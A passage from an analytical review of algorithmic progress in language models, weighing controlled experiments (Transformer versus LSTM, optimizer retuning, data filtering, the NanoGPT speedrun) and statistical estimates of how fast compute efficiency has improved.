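Gundlach and colleagues calculated the 3.7 without new training runs. They assumed that the formula fitted by Hoffmann and colleagues was correct and used it to work out the loss of a model built to Kaplan's proportions. Kaplan's and Hoffmann's proportions nearly agree at the sizes Kaplan tested but diverge as compute grows, so rebalancing helps larger models more, even though it doesn't change the exponent of the best possible curve. The calculation uses Hoffmann's original constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. With the corrected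 constants, the gain at this scale is a little over 2. That would attribute less of the gain to rebalancing and more to the Transformer without changing the total, since the 352 describes a Transformer trained in Kaplan's proportions.

### Efficiency compared with what?

When an efficiency gain depends on compute, the measured pace of progress depends on which older method is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers built to the same recipe, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by 63% a year. But they are always twice as efficient as ordinary dense Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, so yearly progress over that baseline is zero.

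In this example, the gap between the models widens without any new discoveries, because they get more compute each year and the LSTM uses it less and less effectively than the other model. A researcher who saw only the comparison with LSTMs might infer a steady supply of new ideas and expect it to continue.

This matters for the argument about ceilings because people on both sides appeal to the historical rate. An earlier statistical study of published models estimated that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. If most of that gain came from one improvement whose benefit grew with compute budgets, rather than from thousands of separate improvements, we can infer little from the rate about how many discoveries remain, including whether they have run out. The dependence on scale also means that small models have improved much less than large ones, about 8-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP.

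### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest Transformer in the study used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 estimate extrapolates almost five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Checking it directly would require training an LSTM with around 10²⁵ FLOP, which no one has a reason to do. Gundlach and colleagues recalculated the total with the difference between the LSTM's and Transformer's exponents 25% smaller and 25% larger than measured, while keeping both curves matched to the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The Transformer and the rebalancing still made up most of it in every case, so the conclusion that a few changes dominated is much safer than the estimate of 3,360.

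A more serious problem is that the comparison may have favored the Transformer. The team tuned the learning rate for every architecture in the same way, testing eight rates at each of eleven sizes, and checked that a two-layer LSTM did worse than the one-layer version. But most of the LSTM's other settings came from a 2017 recipe for a model of 10 million parameters, and its training signal reached back through only 32 tokens at a time, while the Transformer learned from passages of 128. Turning off the recipe's dropout (randomly disabling parts of the network during training) cut the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. Other settings may matter as much without anyone having noticed, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but very little time learning how to scale LSTMs.

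A badly tuned LSTM would inflate the gain at every size. It would inflate the difference in exponents only if the tuning got worse as the models grew, which is quite possible when settings chosen at one size are reused at the others. Porian and colleagues traced most of Kaplan's error to a similar problem, choices that hurt some model sizes more than others.

Gundlach and colleagues cite some independent support for this finding, a 2021 study of speech models by Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol in which Transformers also had a steeper curve than LSTMs. But a 2022 study of translation found little difference between Transformers and a hybrid that was part LSTM. Hestness and colleagues found no difference between the LSTM and another recurrent network, which is less surprising because both process text one token at a time. A real difference in exponents between Transformers and LSTMs seems likely,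 though its size is uncertain.

The study has no experiments on training data, tokenizers or post-training, so its 88% is a share of only the improvements it covers. It also measures gains only in FLOP. Several of the changes with tiny gains, such as RMSNorm and the newer schedules, make training more stable, and a recipe that saves 5% of the compute and also prevents a failed month-long run is worth more than 5%.

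### Mixture of experts

The most important omission may be that the gains from mixture-of-experts models also grow with scale. In these models, a small trained router chooses a few of many small sub-networks, called experts, to process each token, so the model can have more parameters without doing more arithmetic.

Gundlach and colleagues settled on a factor of 2 after reviewing comparisons that held the number of experts constant. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites two scaling studies with much larger estimates. *Towards Greater Leverage* estimates a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOP, and *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts* estimates 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. Both find that the gain grows with compute, but they disagree on its size, since the smaller estimate is for a hundred times as much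 compute. Gundlach and colleagues accept that newer ways of increasing the number of experts may be scale-dependent, but exclude them because they fall outside the period studied.

Replacing 2 with 7 would raise the total at 2023 compute from 3,360 to nearly 12,000. On a logarithmic scale, 97% of that total would come from changes whose value grows with compute. But the period since 2017 would then include an architectural advance, which would make the record look less like one major idea followed by small refinements.

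### A second attempt to sort the improvements

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, independently divided improvements into those that depend on compute and those that don't. They estimated the Transformer's gain from the translation results in its original paper. The base model used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and did better than a rival system that had used 7.7 × 10¹⁹, about 23 times as much. In another comparison, the larger Transformer roughly matched a rival that had used about 52 times as much compute. They therefore put the gain in compute efficiency at 20 to 50 times.

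The formula fitted to Gundlach's small models gives about 90 for a Transformer with the base model's compute. The two estimates cover different tasks and compare the Transformer with different models, so they needn't match, but they are reassuringly within a factor of about four of each other.

Sanderson and colleagues also trained two sizes of a GPT-2-style model, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each:

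| Change | Gain in the smaller model | Gain in the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Multi-query attention takes SmolLM3's grouped-query attention further by using a single set of keys and values, while sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. Both made training less efficient in the smaller model but barely reduced efficiency in the larger one. Sanderson and colleagues read this as the pattern of an improvement that helps only at scale. But results from two model sizes can't establish that the trend continues until the methods make training more efficient, and developers mainly use both methods to save memory or handle long passages.

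The results for layer normalisation and rotary encoding are harder to reconcile with their interpretation. They class both as independent of compute because both helped at each size, but the combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. This suggests that the improvements fade with scale, in which case a builder who chose them from the small test would expect too much. However, the test used only two sizes and a fixed number of steps, so the decline may be an accident of the setup.

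In these tests, the separate gains nearly multiply. The product of the three gains is 3.65 in the smaller model, where the measured combined gain is 3.48, and 1.92 in the larger one, where the measured gain is 1.80. Gundlach and colleagues found a far bigger shortfall, possibly because they put old parts into a new design. Sanderson and colleagues added new parts to an old design, which avoids the Model T problem.

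### Who tuned the baseline?

The doubt about the LSTM's settings applies to every comparison of methods, because researchers usually tune their own new method more carefully than the one it is meant to replace. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017), Gábor Melis and colleagues tuned several recurrent designs automatically, to compare them fairly. They found that the standard LSTM outperformed newer architectures that had supposedly surpassed it, which meant that some years of published progress had come from more careful tuning of the newer designs.

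Optimizers have a similar history. LAMB, an optimizer for very large batches of text, had a reputation for outperforming Adam (the method AdamW is based on) at batches of 16,384 examples or more. *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (2021) retested Adam with properly tuned settings. At a batch size of 32,768, Adam reached a lower pre-training loss than LAMB, 1.277 against 1.342.

By 2025 there were about a dozen claims to have beaten AdamW, many by a factor of 2. A typical example is *The Sharpness Disparity Principle in Transformers for Accelerating Language Model Pre-Training* (2025), which gives different parts of the network different learning rates and reports a nearly twofold speedup on models with up to 1.1 billion parameters.

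Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared eleven optimizers, including AdamW, after tuning each one separately. They changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept any value that noticeably lowered the loss, and repeated this until no change helped. They did this for several model sizes and amounts of text, and used the results to predict good settings for models of 1.2 billion parameters. They measured each optimizer's speedup by calculating how much text AdamW would have needed to reach the same final loss.

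Many of the earlier claims relied on a poorly tuned baseline. Several papers had trained models of about 100 million parameters using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.0006, taken from the GPT-3 recipe. The best rate Wen and colleagues found at that size was 0.008. Tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW about twice as fast, a speedup as large as those claimed for most of the new optimizers.

No optimizer beat the tuned AdamW by more than a factor of 1.4. The best were Muon, Soap and Kron, which treat each layer's parameters as a matrix, whereas AdamW treats each parameter separately. Muon evens out the strength of the matrix's update across different directions, so that a few don't dominate. The advantage of these methods shrank from about 1.4 in the smallest models to 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters, where it no longer produced better benchmark scores. A curve fitted to the results predicted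 that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion.

That decline may itself be a tuning problem. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked out how the learning rate and weight decay (which pulls parameters towards zero) should change as a network gets wider and deeper. With these rules, Muon and two similar optimizers kept a roughly 1.4-fold advantage from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the advantage quickly disappeared when the rules were wrong. Qiu and colleagues explain that if loss falls with compute at an exponent of 0.05, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to about a 40% difference in compute, so a slightly bad learning rate can eliminate the whole gain.

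The same sensitivity makes it hard to tell whether an optimizer's gain depends on scale. Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, trained more than 250 models with five optimizers and fitted a separate Chinchilla-style formula for each. The fitted floor was 2.11 for AdamW and 1.80 for Scion, a relative of Muon, although a floor set by the text shouldn't depend on the optimizer. The constants had compensated for each other, so very different combinations fit the measurements almost equally well. Volkova and colleagues got steadier results by using the same exponents for all the optimizers and fitting only the multipliers for model size and data separately. This is a sensible way to compare optimizers, but it assumes equal exponents, so it can't detect an optimizer that improves them. Gundlach and colleagues avoid part of the fitting problem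 by using one floor for every architecture and fitting loss to compute alone.

ADANA is one candidate for such an optimizer. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) finds that AdamW needs 1.4 to 1.7 times as much text as Muon, roughly regardless of how long training lasts. ADANA starts behind Muon but has a larger fitted exponent and catches up as training gets longer. Such exponents are unstable, so this needs to be confirmed on bigger models.

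Even the case for AdamW over plain SGD is weaker than it once seemed. In 2025 Teodora Srećković and colleagues reported that SGD, which researchers had thought unsuited to Transformers, came close to Adam when it used very small batches and high momentum. High momentum means that each step keeps most of the direction of earlier ones. Gundlach and colleagues took this approach and got the gap of 1.67 given above, with little sign that it changed with scale. Their SGD runs did very badly with batches larger than 128 passages.

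Small batches don't contain enough text per step to keep thousands of chips busy, so an optimizer that copes with large batches can be valuable to a company with that many chips even if it saves no FLOPs. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon trained a 72-billion-parameter mixture of experts at twice AdamW's batch size, with lower loss and no sudden jumps. Batch size also affects how optimizers rank. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov and colleagues, 2025) ranked two other optimizers above Muon, and Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to the much smaller batches in those tests.

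The advantage of a lower pre-training loss may not last through fine-tuning, either. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* that, with enough pre-training text, models pre-trained with AdamW perform better after fine-tuning than those pre-trained with Muon. The reversal comes at fewer tokens per parameter in larger models, which leading developers are moving toward.

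The disputed gains from optimizers range from nothing to a factor of 2. No plausible retuning would make them comparable to the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which was already about a factor of 6 in the smallest models.

### Few large changes, and what they needed

The tests suggest that a handful of changes produced most of the gains. At least for architectures and optimizers, this fits better with efficiency peaking soon after a new architecture arrives than with many small discoveries compounding. Leading companies may have found better combinations that they haven't published, and improvements in data could follow a different pattern.

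This evidence supports premise 4 less strongly than it first appears to. Of the two large contributions, only the Transformer is clearly a breakthrough. The other, the rebalancing, came from repeating an earlier experiment with better settings, which is very close to ordinary engineering. At the largest scales, it contributed more than the four recipe changes in the retro Transformer combined.

The Transformer would also have been a much smaller breakthrough without the engineering that followed it. By the fitted curves, its advantage over the LSTM grew from a factor of around 90 at the compute of the original base model to 1,300 at 10²² FLOP. This 14-fold increase required little change to the architecture. It came from people building larger clusters, collecting more text and keeping long training runs going. Someone in 2017 who estimated the Transformer's potential from its results so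 far would have guessed far too low.

Forethought also concludes that if an improvement's benefit grows with compute, researchers can notice it more easily as computers get larger. If nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a clumsy version would stand out at once, because losing nine-tenths of a thousandfold advantage still leaves a hundredfold one. On this view, more compute helps less inspired researchers find breakthroughs, so scaling and new ideas are less separate than the debate between Gwern's position and Sutskever's implies.

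Small tests can be misleading when an idea helps only at larger scale. Anyone who had tried sparse attention only on Sanderson's smaller model would have seen it double the compute needed for training and dropped it. Researchers who screen ideas on small models will tend to keep the improvements that help immediately and discard some whose benefits would have grown with scale. They will then find that most of their discoveries were minor.

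## Controlled tests of data quality and training recipes

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same text, so their tests could not measure how much progress came from better data. This omission matters for the argument for a ceiling on progress because public text is finite and cleaning can improve it only by a limited amount.

### Crossing old and new recipes with old and new data

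An experiment published in September 2026 varied both the training data and the training recipe. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters picked one openly published recipe and one public corpus (a collection of training text), then trained models using combinations of these recipes and corpora. The oldest pair was the GPT-2 recipe and OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest pair combined the recipe of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, with UltraFineWeb, a much larger and more carefully filtered corpus.

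The experimenters compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks that consist mostly of multiple-choice questions. Comparing them by loss would have been unfair, because a model has an advantage on text that resembles its training data. They trained at five levels of compute from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, looked for the best model size at each level, and kept the tokenizer and passage length the same.

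At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvements in data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0×, or 1.51× a year. Six years of improvements in training recipes gave 3.7×, or 1.24× a year. Changing both together gave 1.57× a year.

The joint figure is surprisingly low. Gains of 12.0 and 3.7 would multiply to 44, but 1.57 a year compounds to only 15 over six years. The experimenters describe the two gains as mostly independent because the sum of a recipe effect and a corpus effect explained 88% of the variation in scores at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. But effects that add in test scores necessarily multiply in compute only if each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Multiplying the two gains therefore overestimates the total, as it did for architecture changes.

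Some of the results are odd. The recipe of GPT-NeoX, an open model, scored worse than GPT-2's at 10¹⁹ FLOP, although it had done better with less compute. The Pile, which mixes web text with scientific papers, code, patents and legal opinions, did much worse than OpenWebText, probably because OLMES hardly tests that sort of material. The corpora might have ranked quite differently on a set of coding problems. The experimenters mainly tuned the learning rate, and ran each combination in the full grid only once. They think the true uncertainty about the recipes is larger than their error bars, which run from 1.19 to 1.29 a year.

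A bigger problem is that leading models use tens of millions of times as much compute. Better data may matter less to them, because a small model has little capacity to waste on bad text. Better recipes may matter more, since much of the work on recipes has gone into making large amounts of compute usable. A change that keeps a large run from failing may save no compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP but be essential at 10²⁵. The experimenters make this point and don't conclude that model research was only a third as useful as data work.

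### Better data or better use of data?

This result fits the view of Beren Millidge, an AI researcher. In a 2025 essay that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* draws on, he argued that most algorithmic progress is really data progress. His main example was Alibaba's Qwen3 model family, which has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributed almost all of the difference to training on more text that was also much closer to the tasks people test models on. He argued from experience and gave little detailed evidence, but he suggested testing the claim by training models on each combination of old and new recipes with old and new data.

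If Millidge is right, part of the gain from data is like exam preparation, in that a model can improve a lot at the questions it has practised without improving much at anything else. He took the amount of expert work behind such data as a sign that models still lack the core of human learning, which made him expect AGI somewhat later. His view is close to Sutskever's, but it implies steadily rising labour costs more than a hard limit, because builders can keep paying experts to cover one skill after another.

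Hans Gundlach partly disagrees with Millidge. He looked at Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2, which used FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of web pages selected for their educational value. Karpathy needed fewer than 30 billion tokens to match the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a short passage. OpenAI had probably used about 100 billion, three to four times as many. Better text is probably not the only reason for the difference, because OpenAI probably went over the same text about ten times, while Karpathy's model saw fresh text throughout and had a better balance of size and data. Gundlach guesses that text quality accounts for a factor of 2 to 4 over the period, and better use of data for the rest. He finds Millidge's argument more convincing for specialised tests, such as advanced mathematics.

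However, repetition can't explain the 12-fold gain in the crossed experiment. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs only about 6 billion tokens, less than OpenWebText contains. Resemblance between the training text and the test questions is harder to rule out as an explanation.

### When filtering stops helping

Filtering makes the average document better but leaves fewer documents, so its value should depend on how much text a model needs. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), by Sachin Goyal and colleagues, showed this with captioned images. A filter that kept about a tenth of the images helped in short training runs. In longer runs, the model saw each remaining image about 32 times and learned less from it each time. Training on the unfiltered images eventually gave better results because the model repeated them less often.

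Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found the same reversal in language models. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the sample. They trained models of several sizes on each version and on the unfiltered sample, often for many passes, and measured the loss on three collections of cleaner text. At 15 million parameters, the model trained on unfiltered text seemed unlikely ever to catch up with most of the models trained on filtered text. At 330 million or more, the model trained on unfiltered text beat all five after enough training.

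A simplified model shows why size would matter. A linear model of rank r can represent r independent patterns. Suppose that the training data contains ρ patterns from tasks whose inputs don't overlap, and that σ₁, σ₂, … measure their importance, from the largest to the smallest. The lowest error the model can reach is:

error = noise + σ²ᵣ₊₁ + … + σ²ᵨ

If r is smaller than ρ, the patterns in bad text take up space that useful patterns could use. If r is at least as large as ρ, the extra terms disappear and the model can learn the bad text without harm, though it still uses compute on it. Transformers are far more complicated than this, but the experiments fit the same explanation. When Mohri and colleagues added documents whose words they had shuffled at random, a model with 330 million parameters ended up doing better with all but the largest amount.

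False statements should harm a model more than noise does, because a model that reads often enough that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn it. Mohri and colleagues looked for false statements by having an AI model check documents related to exam questions in four subjects. Documents that supported the right answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by more than ten to one.

Developers probably still benefit from filtering at today's scale. Mohri and colleagues project that training on all of a 240-trillion-token copy of Common Crawl would start to work better than training on one standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ FLOP, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for leading pre-training runs. The projection is a long extrapolation from samples of at most 10 billion tokens, and the study didn't include mixtures of experts or synthetic data. But if the direction is right, developers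 can loosen their filters as compute grows, and some of the human judgement that goes into today's corpora will stop mattering.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Small improvements to a recipe are easiest to follow in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in May 2024. Contestants use eight H100 chips to train a small language model, as fast as they can, to a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text. The starting point was a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. Contestants can change almost everything about the training method but not the data. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), which turns the contest into a test for AI agents, likewise forbids them to change the data files.

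The record times come from *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* and from METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do:

| Date | Record | Speedup since the start |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1 |
| January 2025 | about 3 minutes | 15 |
| October 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 19 |
| March 2026 | 1 minute 26 seconds | 31 |

METR later counted 82 records and a 33-fold speedup, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, so the best time had fallen to about 82 seconds.

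Most of the speedup came from routine work. METR sorted the first 77 records by originality, with help from an AI model. Shallow and moderate ideas together produced a speedup factor of about 21, leaving about 1.5 for deeper ones. One record gained 30%, mostly from switching to a newly released software library for attention. An AI system called Station helped set another record and discovered that one of the program's settings had had no effect for months. Ideas that contestants imported unchanged from elsewhere contributed a factor of 6.7, ideas they adapted 3.0, and ideas they invented 1.6.

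The returns diminished, consistent with premise 2. The first 20 records made training about 15 times as fast, or 14% faster per record. The next 57 roughly doubled the speed again, at 1.3% each. By early 2026, *Aster* (2026), a paper about an AI research system, reported a record for cutting the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds. But a plateau did not mean the contest had reached its limit. The record stayed near 3 minutes for the first half of 2025, after contestants had tried a long list of improvements, and then fell by more than half in the next nine months.

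METR also tried to estimate the labour involved. According to The Decoder, interviews with two leading contestants and an AI model's estimates both suggested about 16 hours of work for each 1% of speedup. At that rate, a 33-fold speedup would take about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years for one person, although the early gains probably took less work. Most of the time went on ideas that didn't work. METR considers the figure very uncertain.

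The 31-fold gain in 22 months, more than sixfold a year, overstates the usual pace of progress because the contestants began with an old design and spent the first months catching up with published research. Counting from GPT-2's original training in 2019 is fairer, and METR cites analyses by Parker Whitfill and by Gundlach that both find the required FLOP fell by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year. Gundlach attributes nearly all of the progress within the contest to doing less arithmetic, and only a factor of 1.1 to doing it faster.

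This is still well above the 1.24 a year from better recipes in the crossed experiment, which also compared recipes on the same data. The difference may partly be because contestants tune everything for one model size and one target, whereas OLMo 2's developers needed a recipe that stayed stable in much larger runs.

Some of the contest's gains carry over to larger models. Muon first appeared as the contest's third record, and the developers of two very large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted it. When contestants tried the accumulated improvements on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the gains were only slightly smaller than at 124 million. Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, has warned that certain tricks probably won't scale. Gundlach found no record whose benefit clearly grows with compute the way the Transformer's did.

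The contest must eventually reach a hard limit, because training time can't fall below zero. Fixed delays also take up a larger share of the total as it shrinks. Five seconds spent loading data, for example, would be 0.2% of the original 45 minutes but 6% of 82 seconds. Developers of leading models, by contrast, don't have to keep a fixed target. They can use a faster recipe to train a larger model to a lower loss, and then look for improvements that only matter at the new size.

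### Matching GPT-2 for $73

nanochat, Karpathy's open project for building small chatbots, runs a similar contest with a broader target. It times how long a model takes to match GPT-2 on CORE, a collection of reasoning and knowledge tasks. By his figures, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours at $8 per chip per hour, which comes to about $43,000. Nanochat needs about three hours on eight H100s, at a cost of $73. The cost has therefore fallen by a factor of about 600 in seven years, or by half every nine months.

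Byrnes suggests how the 600 might divide up:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Optimization for the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

He offers this only as a plausible story, to see whether nanochat is consistent with his modest estimate of algorithmic progress. The hardware factor comes from compounding Epoch AI's figure of 30% a year. The other three are guesses that multiply to about 100, and doubling one while halving another would not contradict anything Karpathy measured. Still, the algorithm and data factors together come to 1.7 a year, close to the joint 1.57 in the crossed experiment.

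Data has the largest factor because nanochat trains on educational web pages, and CORE tests the kind of knowledge they contain. Byrnes would expect a smaller benefit if the target were loss on general text. The factors are also for a target that the field passed long ago, so they can't show how much further the same improvements will take the best models.

### How much text is left

Mohri and colleagues cite an estimate that the internet holds 200 to 500 trillion tokens of text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a pre-training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 41 trillion. One widely used filter leaves 3.8 trillion tokens of Common Crawl, and the returns from repeating text diminish after about four passes. Four passes would provide 15 trillion tokens, so developers who relied on text this clean would already have too little for such a run. The unfiltered copy has 240 trillion tokens, enough in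 a single pass for a run with about 35 times as much compute. Developers who train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter would run out sooner.

The shortage brings diminishing returns more than an abrupt stop, because developers can accept worse text, repeat good text, or make the model larger than they otherwise would. If they trained on all 240 trillion tokens, the data penalty in the corrected Chinchilla formula would be about 0.011, compared with 0.075 for Chinchilla. With a fixed recipe and a fixed supply of text, that penalty would limit how far loss could fall, but the formula assumes that the extra text is as useful as the original, which unfiltered web pages probably aren't.

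### Making new data

Developers can also have models write training text. A commenter on Byrnes's essay notes that Moonshot AI had a model rephrase documents for Kimi K2, which worked better than repeating the originals. In distillation, a small model learns from the output of a larger one. Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of the fall in the cost of running a model of a given quality. However, matching a larger model this way doesn't show that the best models can improve by the same method. The crossed experiment tested neither rephrasing nor distillation, so it doesn't show whether synthetic data can extend the supply of training data for the best models.

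People are another source of training data. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations, and the startup Mechanize turns real software into practice environments for reinforcement learning. Millidge put the revenue of the data suppliers Scale AI and Surge AI at around $1 billion each. This kind of data is expensive, but models can learn skills from it that few people have written down in detail.

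Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines whether data will become a bottleneck. It distinguishes between quantity (more of the same kind of data), quality (better demonstrations of the same skills) and coverage (skills that the data doesn't yet contain). It focuses on AI systems that take over AI research and improve their own software faster and faster, but much of the argument also applies to ordinary progress. Forethought thinks limited quantity and quality are already reducing the gains from larger pre-training runs, and that poor coverage could delay the automation of AI research. For instance, the internet contains plenty of finished code but few records of how a good researcher chooses what to try.

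Forethought expects data quality to become harder to improve once it matches the best that human experts can produce. Until then, builders can filter out poor text, hire better experts or copy existing software. Beyond that point, AI systems have to produce demonstrations better than any they have seen. Forethought argues that they can, by thinking longer about each example or by practising on problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. The second method works best in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. It's less clear how well it works where no such check exists.

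A related difficulty is that if an AI system invents a successor to the Transformer, models will have no existing material to learn it from. Today's models understand the Transformer because they have read a vast number of tutorials, discussions and programs that use it. Current models learn poorly from a few examples, so Forethought doubts that adding a paper by the inventor to the next model's training data would be enough, and thinks the system would need to generate a whole literature.

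Forethought nevertheless concludes that these problems would slow progress without stopping it from accelerating. Suppose three successive advances would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If the lack of human data makes each take 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so each is still faster than the last. This conclusion depends on the percentage delay staying about the same. If good data becomes harder to make as AI systems move beyond what people have written, later advances could be delayed by a larger percentage than earlier ones, and the acceleration could disappear. Forethought's best evidence against a large effect is that data in some fields has already come close to the level of top experts, and progress there may not have slowed.

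Forethought accepts that, for most jobs outside AI research, today's methods would need an enormous amount of data, which companies might refuse to share. It expects AI systems to get around this by discovering a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. It points out that learning algorithms often transfer well even when trained networks don't, as with AlphaZero, which mastered both chess and Go with the same procedure. But such an algorithm would be a breakthrough, so Forethought agrees with premise 4 here and disputes only how hard the breakthrough will be to find.

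## Statistical estimates from published models

Most controlled tests use small models, but published models include very large ones. Published models also have release dates, test scores and often estimates of their training compute. Researchers have used these records to estimate the pace of software progress, which should be slowing if builders are running out of improvements.

### Two ways to estimate the rate

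The simpler method is to pick a score and track the least compute anyone has used to reach it. Suppose, for illustration, that a model from 2020 scores 60% on some test with 8 × 10²² FLOP, one from 2021 reaches it with 4 × 10²², and one from 2023 with 10²². The compute required has halved every year. But with so few models, one extra result can change the estimate greatly. If another developer had reached 60% in 2023 with 10²¹ FLOP, the requirement would have fallen 80-fold in three years, or by a factor of 4.3 a year.

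The other method is to fit a formula to many models at once, including those with different scores. Suppose that two models from 2020 score 40 with 10²² FLOP and 50 with 10²³, so a tenfold increase in compute is worth 10 points. A model from 2022 then scores 72 with 10²⁴ FLOP. Compute explains a score of 60, which leaves 12 points for two years of better software, or 6 a year. To convert points into compute:

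yearly gain = 10^(points per year from software ÷ points per tenfold increase in compute)

This method gives a gain of 10^(6/10), or a factor of about 4 a year. It uses more of the data, but the result depends heavily on how much a tenfold increase in compute raises the score. If the larger 2020 model had scored 54, compute would seem more valuable and the estimated gain from software would drop to a factor of 1.4 a year. If it had scored 48, the estimate would rise to a factor of 10.

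### Early estimates from image recognition

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used the first method. They trained later image-recognition networks, mostly from public code, and measured how much compute each needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 network whose five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of test pictures. By 2019 the most efficient design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months, so efficiency had grown by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Over the same period, Moore's law would have made hardware 11 times as efficient.

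Small choices changed the estimated efficiency gain a lot. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images. If its developers had stopped there, the estimated gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also gave the later designs a smoother learning-rate schedule, which often made them look two to four times as efficient.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, pointed out that the choice of target score matters even more. An old network can reach an easy score with a little more compute, so new designs seem to save little, but it might never reach a hard score with any realistic amount of compute, in which case nearly all the progress is attributed to new designs. They calculated that the choice of target could change the estimated pace about tenfold. They therefore fitted a formula to published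 results and found that the compute requirement halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the second method to text. They gathered over 200 evaluations of language models on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. Their formula resembles the Chinchilla formula without its floor, but better software makes each parameter and each token of training text go further every year:

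loss = A ÷ (N × n^t)^a + B ÷ (D × d^t)^b

N and D again stand for parameters and training text, and t is the number of years since a reference date. If n is 1.5, a model with 100 parameters performs as well as one with 150 parameters did a year earlier. The factor d applies to text in the same way. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the yearly gain in compute efficiency is n × d.

By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.7 times a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. When Ho and colleagues pooled the ten versions of the formula that best predicted results held back from the fit, the median was similar, at 7.8 months, but the interval widened to 1.5 to 17.6 months. As a check, they also used the fixed-score method and found that the compute needed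 to match GPT-2 halved every 6 months, compared with every 15 months for Megatron-LM.

Extending the trend from 2014, the date of the earliest model in the dataset with known training compute, to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold. This total is much less certain than the yearly rate because errors in the rate compound. Over ten years, the gain is about 340-fold if the required compute halves every 14.3 months, but more than 100 million-fold if it halves every 4.5 months. Ho and colleagues didn't observe a gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data, and they warn that modern methods may save much less compute in small models.

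Ho and colleagues also estimated the Transformer's contribution by letting their formula give Transformers a lower loss than other designs of the same size and date. The compute-equivalent gain was 7.2 (interval 3.3 to 45.7), which Epoch AI equates to almost two years of ordinary progress. At 10²² FLOP, the estimate was 6.6, whereas Gundlach and colleagues got 352 at roughly that scale by extrapolating from small experiments. A likely reason is that the formula used the same scaling exponents for Transformers and older networks. Ho and colleagues tested a version with separate exponents, and it predicted the held-back results about as well, so the published scores neither confirm nor rule out the steeper curve that Gundlach and colleagues measured.

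### Dividing the credit between compute and algorithms

Ho and colleagues attribute 60–95% of the performance gains to larger models and more training text, and 5–40% to better algorithms. They calculated these shares with Shapley values, a method from game theory that accounts for how the benefit of one change depends on which changes came before it. Erdil and Besiroglu had already applied this method to image recognition.

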